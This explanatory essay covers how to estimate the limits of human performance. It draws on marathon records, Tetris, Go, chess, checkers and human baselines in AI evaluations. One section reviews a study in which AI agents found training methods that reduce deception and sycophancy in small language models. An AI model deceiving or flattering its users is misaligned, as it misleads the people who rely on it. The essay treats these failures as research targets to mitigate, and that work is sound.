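The new shoes combine a light, springy foam with a curved carbon-fibre plate. In laboratory tests that Arderiu and de Fondeville review, the shoes reduced the energy needed to run by 4% on average, which in theory makes a runner 2% to 3% faster. A comparison of elite marathon times with and without the shoes suggested a gain of 1% to 3%.

The record allows a rough check of the estimated shoe effect. From 2003 to 2014, before the shoes, it improved by about 11 seconds a year. At that rate it would have reached about 2:00:53 by April 2026. Sawe ran 83 seconds, or 1.1%, faster than that, which is at the low end of the estimates. The calculation is crude because it depends on which records it starts and ends with, and because it includes the effects of everything else that changed after 2014.

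*A minimal power model for human running performance* (2018) estimates that Eliud Kipchoge of Kenya, the marathon record holder at the time, could have run a marathon in just under two hours with either a 16% increase in long-distance endurance, which seemed unrealistic, or an increase of about 1.3% in his speed at maximum oxygen uptake. Improving his running economy, the energy he used at a given speed, by only about 1% could have provided that extra speed.

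Rules decide how much of such a gain counts. In January 2020, World Athletics, the sport's governing body, banned soles thicker than 40 mm and shoes with more than one plate. It also restricts pacemaking. Kipchoge ran a marathon in 1:59:40 in Vienna in 2019, but not under the official rules. His best official time was then 2:01:39. Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026) describes how 41 pacemakers took turns around him in Vienna while a car projected a laser line onto the road to show the pace.

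Training, food and weather also matter. Mark Connick, a sports scientist at Queensland University of Technology, attributes the London times to exceptional physiology, years of high-volume training, efficient movement, shoes, fuelling and good conditions. According to Smithsonian magazine, he thinks Sawe's training volume, which most athletes could not tolerate, probably played a big role. In València in December 2026, the men's winner ran 2:03:11. Infobae's *Deriba da la sorpresa y Ngetich prolonga su idilio con València* (2026) attributes the slower-than-expected times there to rain.

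Some of the fastest runners are also new to the event. Kejelcha was running his first marathon in London, and Sawe did not start racing internationally on the roads until he was 26, according to NBC Sports (2026). The author of the *Significance* projection partly credits faster times after 1970 to a growing number of professionals, and left out results before 1988 because the population of top runners had changed so much. (How the best result depends on the number of people who try is a question of its own.)

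Times alone cannot separate these causes, because they changed together. Arderiu and de Fondeville assumed that nobody raced in the new shoes before 2018 and everybody did afterwards, so their model counts any other sudden change in that year as an effect of the shoes. They found no significant shoe effect in the men's half marathon and could not explain why.

### Technique in classic Tetris

Technique is easier to isolate in classic Tetris, the 1989 version for the Nintendo Entertainment System, because the game and its controller have stayed the same. Players steer falling pieces to form complete rows, and the pieces fall faster at higher levels. From level 29, a piece falls about 60 rows per second and crosses an empty 20-row board in a third of a second. Holding down a direction button moves the piece sideways at most ten columns per second, so it can move only three or four columns before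 it lands, but reaching the edge can take five. Players long regarded level 29 as the human limit and called it the "kill screen".

Players got past this limit by pressing the button repeatedly instead of holding it down. In 2011 Thor Aackerlund reached level 30 by "hypertapping", tensing the arm so that the thumb vibrates on the button. About ten years later, players developed "rolling", in which the fingers of one hand drum on the back of the controller and push it against the thumb of the other hand. Rolling produces about 20 presses per second, enough to move a piece six or seven columns in the same third of a second. In December 2023 Willis Gibson, aged 13, reached level 157, where the game crashed.

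An endpoint estimate from games before 2011 would have put the limit close to level 29, probably with a narrow margin of error, because so many of the best games ended there. More data from people holding down the button could not have shown what rolling would do. Players in 1989 had the same controller and the same hands, but nobody knew the technique. Level 157 was therefore beyond the 1989 limit if the definition holds knowledge fixed, as Einmahl and Magnus's does, but within it if the definition fixes only the equipment and rules.

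### What people have learned from AI

Players can also get new knowledge from AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and superhuman programs became available to players the following year. To study how human play changed, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), used the superhuman program KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's choice. A move that left the chance three percentage points lower than KataGo's choice scored 97 out of 100.

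The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Ordinary moves improved by an average of 0.60 percentage points of winning chance. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gains would add up to roughly 18 percentage points.

Novel moves improved even more, by 1.11 points. Shin and colleagues counted one novel move per game, the first to depart from every sequence in their earlier records. These moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before AlphaGo and 0.09 points lower afterwards. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

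Memorising the computer's moves does not fully explain the improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

Comparing play before and after 2016 cannot by itself rule out other causes of improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes stronger evidence from South Korea, where Go players in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports another study in which the improvement levelled off at two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

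People still play far worse than the programs, however. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Taken at face value, the gap implies that the best human would score less than one point in 1,000 games. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to another version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

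In chess, researchers have tried to teach people a program's knowledge directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the neural network of the self-taught program AlphaZero for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans. They kept patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human ones. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same ideas.

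The four participants together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, but by very different amounts. One went from none to five out of 12, and another from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Of the 13 ideas tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The experiment had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for the strange moves it tends to play. The player with the lowest starting score gained most and the one with the highest gained least, a pattern that luck in the first round tends to produce. The experiment did not test whether any of them played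 better in real games.

AlphaGo beat a leading player of 2016, who had grown up without superhuman programs to learn from, and the professionals of 2021 were a stronger group. An estimate of the human limit in Go that is compared with AI therefore needs to state its date and whether the players trained with AI. A marathon limit also needs to state its date, along with the shoes, pacing, course and drug rules it assumes. For 2006 and the conditions it assumed, the figure of 2:04:06 slightly underestimated how much faster men could run, but as a permanent limit it was too slow by at least 4 minutes 36 seconds.

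## How the best result depends on the number of people who try

A marathon record can fall because more people take up running, even if shoes, training and rules stay the same. Each extra runner has a chance of beating the best time so far, and a slower runner leaves it unchanged. The fastest of a million runners will therefore usually beat the fastest of a thousand, even if both groups have the same average speed and vary by the same amount.

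The same reasoning shows where a champion is likely to come from. Suppose one town has 100 chess players and another has 1,000, with the same mix of abilities. Each of the 1,100 players is equally likely to be the strongest, so the chance that the strongest lives in the smaller town is 100 in 1,100, or about 9%.

### The expected best of n people

To work out how far the best person is likely to stand above the average, statisticians often assume that ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They measure distance from the average in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread chosen so that about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. Let φ(x) be the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) the share of people below x. The expected value of the best of n people is then

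n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where the integral runs over all values of x. The term φ(x) is the relative chance that a particular person is at x, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that the other n − 1 people are all lower. The factor n is there because any of them could be the best.

A computer can evaluate the integral easily. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) contains a short program for the expected gap between the best and the worst of n people, which is twice the expected best. The gap is 3.08 SD for ten people and 5.02 for 100, so the best are 1.54 and 2.51 SD above the average. For up to 100 million people, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers a formula that needs only a calculator:

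expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4.

| Number of people | Expected best, SD above average | √(2 ln n) | Standard deviation of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 0.25 |

The best result improves more slowly as the group grows. Going from 10 people to 100 adds almost a full SD, but adding about the same amount again takes a hundredfold increase from 10,000 people to a million. On a scale like IQ, with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, the best of a thousand people would score about 149 and the best of a million about 173.

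Many texts use the simpler expression √(2 ln n), which is too high at all these sizes, by 0.6 SD for ten people and 0.4 SD for a million. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* treats it as an upper bound and calls it hopelessly inaccurate in small samples. The error is worse when someone uses a champion's result to estimate the size of the population. A best result of 4.86 SD implies about a million people, but the simpler expression would give about 135,000.

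The last column of the table shows how much the best result depends on luck. The champions of two statistically identical groups of 1,000 people typically differ by about 0.4 SD. That is well over half of what a tenfold increase in group size would add to the best result, so one champion is weak evidence about the group they came from.

### The participation debate in chess

Researchers have debated the effect of numbers most in chess, where far more men than women compete. In January 2026 FIDE listed 14,671 active men and 753 active women with ratings of at least 2100, and all of the top 100 were men. According to the participation hypothesis, the best men are stronger than the best women mainly because more men play.

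Charness and Gerchak (1996), in *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, turned this into a rule of thumb. They showed that, for several distributions, the best result rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the group's size, by about 0.7 SD per step. Each step must be a tenfold increase in size, because the table gives gains of 0.73 SD from 100 to 1,000 people and 0.61 SD from 1,000 to 10,000. The differences the rule predicted between men and women, and between countries, were very close to the real ones.

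*Why are the best women so good at chess?* (Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, 2008) compared the 100 best German men with the 100 best German women. The men were stronger, but 96% of the difference would be expected from the greater number of men who play. Comparing 100 players of each sex makes the result depend much less on a single exceptional person than comparing the two champions would.

The psychologist Robert Howard had already objected to the hypothesis in 2006, arguing that the gap between top men and women had not followed changes in participation. *Participation rates and the difference in performance of women and men* (2007) replied that his analysis was misleading and that the data were consistent with the hypothesis.

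Howard studied the question again in 2014, using players with at least 650 games on FIDE's records, and concluded that the smaller number of women playing could not fully explain the gap at the very top. Smerdon (2015), in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2*, points out that players with so many games are mostly professionals, whom a break to have children can set back. FIDE's list also keeps the ratings of people who stop playing, and more women stop. In Georgia, where about 30% of players are women, Howard found a smaller gap than elsewhere, but only 12 Georgian women had played enough games to be included.

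Michael Knapp objected that the model of Bilalić and colleagues predicts the ratings of the very best players badly, and he used a method based only on players' ranks. Smerdon answers that this method discards useful information. In April 2015, Carlsen was rated 70 points above Fabiano Caruana, who was one point above Nakamura, but in a ranking each gap counts as one place.

Knapp was right about the tails, though. A reader of Smerdon's post calculated that the 178,969 men on FIDE's January 2015 list had an average rating of 1866 and a standard deviation of 288. If their ratings followed a normal curve, the best man would be rated about 3170, about 300 points above Carlsen. Comparing one group's best with another's partly cancels this kind of error, but the error still makes a figure as exact as 96% hard to trust.

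The two groups may also differ in more than size. Kisida, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for the Queen's Gambit*, followed 106,398 Americans who started tournament chess between the ages of 3 and 15. Boys were already ahead of girls in their first year with a reliable rating, which requires 25 games. The gap was 186 points at the median and between 155 and 205 at the other levels the study lists.

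Kisida and colleagues also tested the participation hypothesis. They pooled boys and girls, drew 10,000 pairs of random groups the same sizes as the real groups of boys and girls, and looked at the gaps between them in the top 1%. These gaps were small compared with the real ones, reaching a tenth of their size only at the 99.5th percentile.

The test is weaker evidence about participation than it appears to be, because it compares boys and girls at the same percentile, and a percentile barely depends on the size of the group. The person at the 99th percentile is about tenth out of 1,000 or hundredth out of 10,000. Bilalić and colleagues compared the top 100 of each sex, whose ratings depend heavily on how many people play. The American data do undermine the assumption that boys and girls who play chess start out with the same distribution of skill, but they don't show why the distributions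 would differ. Girls' ratings rose about as much per game as boys' did, and the gap was slightly smaller in counties with a larger share of female players.

### Differences in spread

The best result also depends on how much people vary. In *Anyone for chess?*, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort uses the approximation

expected best ≈ average + SD × √(2 ln n)

to compare two countries with the same average. The SD multiplies the whole second term, while n enters only through the square root of a logarithm, so a small difference in spread can outweigh a large difference in numbers. Suppose that both countries average 100 on some scale, but country A has an SD of 15 and country B an SD of 16. For their best people to be equal, A's population has to be B's population raised to the power (16/15)², or about 1.14. If B has a million people, A needs nearly seven million. Exact expected values give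 about five and a half million, because the approximation is a little off even here.

Hjort then fitted curves to the FIDE ratings above 2100. The standard deviation was 120 points for men and 98 for women, and he concluded that this difference in variability was the main reason for the gap between the top men and the top women. He did not deny that the number of players of each sex also matters.

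There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, the spread above a threshold depends on the group's average as well as its overall spread. The reader's figures for 2015 put the average woman 151 points below the average man. If both sexes had normal distributions with an SD of 288 and averages that far apart, the SDs above 2100 would be about 136 for men and 117 for women. Most of the difference that Hjort found could therefore come from a difference in averages. Second, Discover's *King Me* describes a study of American players by Chabris and Glickman, which covered a wider range of players and found no greater variance among men and, in most age groups, slightly more among women.

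The number of players also matters a good deal in Hjort's own model. On the curve he fitted to women, the expected top rating among 14,671 players is about 150 points higher than among 753. The actual gap between Carlsen (2840) and Hou Yifan, the top woman (2613), was 227 points. But the curve for men puts the expected top rating about 200 points above Carlsen's, so neither curve is reliable at the highest ratings.

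On this evidence, differences in the number of players explain a substantial part of the gap at the top of chess, but nobody has established exactly how much. The share depends on the shape of the tail, where there are few players to test any model, and on whether the people who take up chess are alike to begin with. The same problems arise when using population size to estimate how good the best human could be. This method is much better at showing how the best result changes with the number of people who try than at predicting how good that result will be.

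### Marion Tinsley and Chinook

In checkers, the best demonstrated play depended on one man, Marion Tinsley, an American mathematics professor. He lost only seven games in the last 45 years of his life, according to *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996). Most opponents played him only for a draw, and he once gave up the game for twelve years because he had no competition. In *A Checkered Career* (Sports Illustrated, 1992), he said he would be surprised if somebody could beat him.

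Tinsley became interested in checkers after reading a book about it. Without him, his rivals would have set the standard for a program to beat. Soon after his death, the top three players were rated 2632, 2631 and 2625, so there was no obvious successor.

Two of Tinsley's seven losses were to Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues built at the University of Alberta. Tinsley had won their first match, in 1990, by one game to none with 13 draws. In the game he won, he immediately warned Schaeffer about Chinook's tenth move. The program was searching twenty moves ahead and calculated that it had an advantage. It would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to find that the move lost.

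Tinsley and Chinook played for a new man-machine world title in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33, and Chinook forfeited one of the games he won from a drawn position. This is weak evidence that Tinsley was the better player, because if two equal players have six decisive games, a given player wins at least four of them about a third of the time.

Schaeffer's team then improved Chinook's search, its endgame databases and its library of openings for a rematch in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of his health and gave up the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer a week later, and he died in April 1995. The six draws are almost no evidence of who was stronger, because about 85% of the games in London were draws, and six in a row had a chance of about 37% if neither player had changed.

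Tinsley and Chinook could then be compared only through their results against other opponents. Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human, took Tinsley's place in Boston and drew the match against Chinook, with one win each and 18 draws. Chinook beat him in January 1995 by one win to none, with 31 draws. Tinsley had beaten Lafferty in 1987 by two wins to none, with 36 draws. Against Lafferty, Tinsley therefore scored 53% of the points and Chinook scored 51% over its two matches, a difference that one or two games could reverse.

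Chinook lost only one of its 152 games against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995, so it was very probably stronger than any human alive after Tinsley died in April 1995. His death made it much easier to claim that Chinook was better than the best living human, although the program had not changed. No further match could show whether Chinook had passed the demonstrated best, set by Tinsley. That question mattered until Schaeffer's team solved checkers and a program could play it perfectly.

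### How many experts a panel needs

Checkers at least had championships, so everyone knew whom Chinook had to beat. In most professions nobody knows who the best person is, and researchers test an AI system against an expert panel, the people they actually recruit. If they choose n people at random from a large population, the chance that at least one belongs to the top share t is

1 − (1 − t)^n.

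If n people are chosen at random, the probability that none of them is in the top share t of the population is (1 − t)^n. A panel therefore needs 299 people to have a more than 95% chance of including someone from the top 1%, 59 for the top 5%, and 29 for the top 10%.

The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a system beats all 28 members of a random panel. If more than about 10% of the population were better than the system, a panel of 28 would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time. We can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 10% are better, though 5% still could be.

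| People on the panel | Chance of including someone from the top 10% | Chance of including someone from the top 1% | Share of the population that may still be better than a system that beats the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 53% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| 28 | 95% | 25% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 3% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1% |

For panels of ten or more, the last column is close to 3 divided by the number of people. CheXNet, the chest X-ray program, was compared with only four radiologists. Even if it had outperformed all four, and they had been a random sample, more than half of all radiologists might still have been better than the program.

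These figures assume that every member of the panel performs at their true level. In practice, a top expert can have a bad day, so a system may beat a panel that includes people who are usually better than it. The formula also covers only the chance of including someone from a top share of the field. Including the single best person requires a much larger panel. If a field has 1,000 people, a random panel has to include 950 of them to have a 95% chance of containing the best one.

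Researchers can improve their chances by recruiting people with strong reputations, but reputation is an imperfect guide to skill. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that when two measures are imperfectly correlated, the person who is best on one becomes less likely to be best on the other as the group grows. The most famous radiologist is probably very good at reading X-rays but is unlikely to be the best in the world. The formula also doesn't apply to people selected this way, because it works only for random samples.

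### The comparison with 28 alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a comparison that included 28 experts, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that make small language models behave better. The study covered ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed, tested and improved methods for up to 48 hours. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result.

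For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

The data do not show that at most 10% of alignment researchers are better than the agents, partly because the 28 experts on the panel were not a random sample. They came from a contractor's pool of vetted experts, and each needed at least a year of technical safety research and a paper on one of the ten failures. They are therefore probably better than the average person in the field. But, as Chen and colleagues note, they may not represent the strongest researchers, and staff at leading AI companies may have more resources and stronger incentives. No one knows which population the panel represents, so percentages of the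 panel can't be reliably generalized to alignment researchers as a whole.

The number 28 also overstates the competition on any single failure, because each idea competed only on the failure it was meant to fix. For example, six researchers worked on deception, and a system that beats six random experts may still be worse than 39% of the population they were drawn from.

The two sides also had very different numbers of attempts. The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If people and agents had equally good ideas, the best of 150 would be expected to lie 2.65 SD above the average, and the best of six only 1.27 SD. The agents' methods were not independent, since each built on earlier ones, but the example shows how large a lead extra attempts can create. Part of that lead would also come from luck in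 the scoring, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Deception is the clearest example of how much this matters. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the six researchers' methods closed 20%, but the first figure averages only the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the proposal closed about two-thirds of the gap. The agents still lead when only the best methods are compared, but by much less.

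If the 28 researchers had been a random sample, the comparison would support only the claim that at most about 10% of such researchers, each choosing a failure and working for up to eight hours without running an experiment, would have an idea that beats the agents' best method for that failure. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison of ability. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher cost $150, so agents would probably make more attempts than people in real use too.

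### Small and new fields

The researchers in that comparison had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, whereas Tinsley had played checkers for more than 40 years before his match against Chinook in London. When a field is only a few years old, few people have tried it and nobody has decades of practice, so the best demonstrated result may be far below the attainable limit.

Kisida and colleagues report a FIDE estimate that more than 25 million school-age children play chess competitively. If performance is normally distributed, the expected best of 25 million people is about 5.5 SD above the average, while the expected best of 300 is about 2.9 SD above it. The best person in a field of 300 could therefore be about 2.6 SD below the best in a field as large as chess, and the small field's lack of practice could widen the gap. An AI system could beat all 300 people and still be worse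 than the best humans would be if as many took up the field as play chess.

The real distance is probably smaller, because people with a talent for a subject are more likely to choose it and stay. Among the young American players, those rated 100 points higher were 8% less likely to quit in a given year. In the extreme case where the 300 most talented people in the world all joined the field, adding millions more would not improve the best result. It is hard to know how close a field comes to this extreme, particularly when most people have never heard of the field.

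New members also add less if they all learn the same methods. In Hjort's version of the formula for correlated abilities, the expected lead of the best over the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two people. With a correlation of 0.5, the lead is 29% smaller. A shared weakness also holds everyone back, and recruiting more people with the same training does not remove it. Professional Go had many strong players, but their play barely improved for decades before AlphaGo. The demonstrated best can therefore be far from the attainable limit even in a large population, although this is more likely in a small one.

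## Measuring top performance with recruited experts

When there are no records or ratings, researchers have to recruit people and test them. The resulting human baseline can be a less reliable measure of top performance than official race times, because the people tested may be doing an unfamiliar task for an hourly wage, while the athletes trained for years and wanted to win.

A baseline's meaning depends partly on its reference population, the group of people it should represent, such as all practising radiologists. It also depends on elicitation, which is the time, pay, tools, preparation and instructions that determine how much of their ability people show on a test.

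In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common. They recommend ways to design, run and report baselines.

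*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of comparison.

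### Choosing the people

Researchers first have to decide which people the baseline should represent. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers.

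Twenty-one doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried to diagnose the 56 most recent cases. On average they got 19.9% right, and the best doctor got 41%. Microsoft's system, which has OpenAI's o3 model play a panel of five doctors, got about 80% right on the full set of cases while spending less on tests than the doctors did. Its most accurate version got 85.5% right, at more than twice the doctors' cost.

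All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Their average is a reasonable baseline for what a family doctor could do alone, but it underestimates the best diagnosticians. Testing an oncologist on the cancer cases and a neurologist on the brain cases could overestimate human performance, because in practice someone first has to work out which specialist the patient needs. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

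Expertise can also be narrower than a job title suggests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals, most of them outside contractors, to find out how long tasks take people. As a check, the researchers also gave contractors some real problems from METR's code that its maintainers had already solved.

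| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part (slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and two of their four solutions were worse. They could program, but they didn't know this project, and some had to look up the tools it used. The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A time horizon therefore describes the work of a skilled newcomer. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the context.

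Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 110 minutes for o3. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, the same performance would count as a horizon of 6 to 22 minutes. At a doubling time of seven months, that difference equals 16 to 29 months of progress. Four problems are too few for an exact conversion, but the difference is large enough to matter.

Recruitment can skew a baseline even when the participants come from the right population. A critic in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Most of the professionals had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may well be faster than ordinary programmers. But one of the main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still. A baseline can therefore be too high for the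 typical practitioner while remaining below the demonstrated best.

### Preparation, time, tools and pay

People taking an unfamiliar test spend part of their time learning how it works. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Practice would remove most of that time, but too much practice on the test itself can raise scores above what the same people would achieve on similar work.

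Atari video games are an early example of a human baseline set with little preparation. In 2015 DeepMind compared its game-playing program with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. By 2020 a DeepMind program had beaten the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. But other researchers compared programs of that period with human world records and found that the programs were far behind on most games. The tester's scores fairly represent a competent player after brief practice, but they understate the best human performance.

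The time limit can determine whether people or AI score higher. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, but a short limit still favours whichever side starts faster. The doctors in Microsoft's test had no formal limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged only 11.8 minutes per case.

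Microsoft also told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. It had good reason to, since the cases are online and a search could have turned up the published answer, making the scores too high. But doctors normally look things up and consult colleagues, so the ban probably made their scores too low. With unpublished cases, Microsoft could have let the doctors search without this risk.

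When experts use AI tools, their scores partly reflect the AI's contribution as well as their own skill. The experts who set METR's baseline on RE-Bench could use such tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be too high.

Pay affects both how hard people try and what they try to do. METR gave its contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues found that this encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, but the contractors' own time horizon, calculated by the method Kwa and colleagues used for AI, was about 1.5 hours. They consider that figure artificially low. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, written by someone who created one of the tasks, gives similar reasons for distrusting the baselines.

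Better incentives could greatly change the comparison. The online post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with METR's contractors directly. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on that measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The post's forecast for when AI will reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026, because the models are improving quickly.

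### Scoring the attempts

After the test, researchers have to decide which attempts to count and how to average them. METR bases a task's length only on successful attempts, partly because many failures had causes that would not apply to a model, such as boredom. But people who would have needed longest are also the most likely to fail, so leaving out failures makes long tasks look shorter than they are. METR averages the times using the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. According to METR, an ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer.

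Another error is to apply a baseline from one set of questions to a different set. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with more than half an hour per question and unrestricted use of the web.

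AI developers usually report results on a subset called GPQA Diamond. It has 198 questions, chosen because both experts who checked them answered correctly and most non-experts did not. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the 65% score under this subset, but the score comes from the full test. insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) gives 69.7% for experts on Diamond without citing a source, and labindex.pages.dev gives 81.3%.

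None of these figures is a safe baseline. If the selection rule was as strict as usually described, the experts who checked the questions would score 100% on Diamond by definition. The 81.3% figure suggests that the rule was looser, but even a looser rule would inflate the scores of experts whose own answers helped decide which questions stayed in. The 65% figure understates expert performance on Diamond, because it includes questions that Diamond drops for being faulty or too hard for the experts. A proper baseline needs experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

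The choice of expert score matters less now that the leading models exceed all four. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the best models at about 95% in September 2026. But a model that scored 78% on its release would have exceeded only three of the four expert scores.

### TasteVal, a deliberately high baseline

Few studies have put as much effort into measuring human performance as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The benchmark measures how well someone designs experiments and interprets the results when the problem is already fixed, which is one part of what AI researchers call research taste. Its eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data and pre-training language models.

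Human and AI participants describe each experiment in words instead of writing code. The same AI coding agent then runs each experiment on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the result. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours and use the chip for up to 40 of them.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience directly related to their tasks. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before they saw their task in full, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the field and writing a short review of it. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

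Taking the best human attempt favors the humans, because a model's result is an average over six attempts at each task. With an average of three experts per task, the best would be expected to score about 0.85 standard deviations above their mean, though part of that lead would be luck. The best attempt still does not show what the best researchers in the world can do, because three randomly chosen experts include someone from the top 10% only 27% of the time.

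The main result is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Suppose the best expert reaches their final score after 40 hours, and a model passes that score after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model never passes the expert's final score, the calculation is reversed, using the time when the expert passed the model's final score.

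The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Three other models also came out ahead of the experts in the standard set-up, at 1.72, 1.60 and 1.29, but their intervals included 1. (For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn measure against an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and then convert the result into human terms.)

The multiplier depends on how good the experts are. If a better expert in the example had finished with a score of 1.3, which the model reached only after 36 hours, the model's multiplier would have been 1.1 instead of 2, even though its own performance was the same. The confidence interval accounts for variation across tasks and model runs but holds the human results fixed, so it doesn't show how much the multiplier would vary with a different group of 24 experts.

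A multiplier of 2.3 can also come from a small lead in the final score, because progress on these tasks slows over time and a small improvement can take many hours of computing. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 finished at 1.14.

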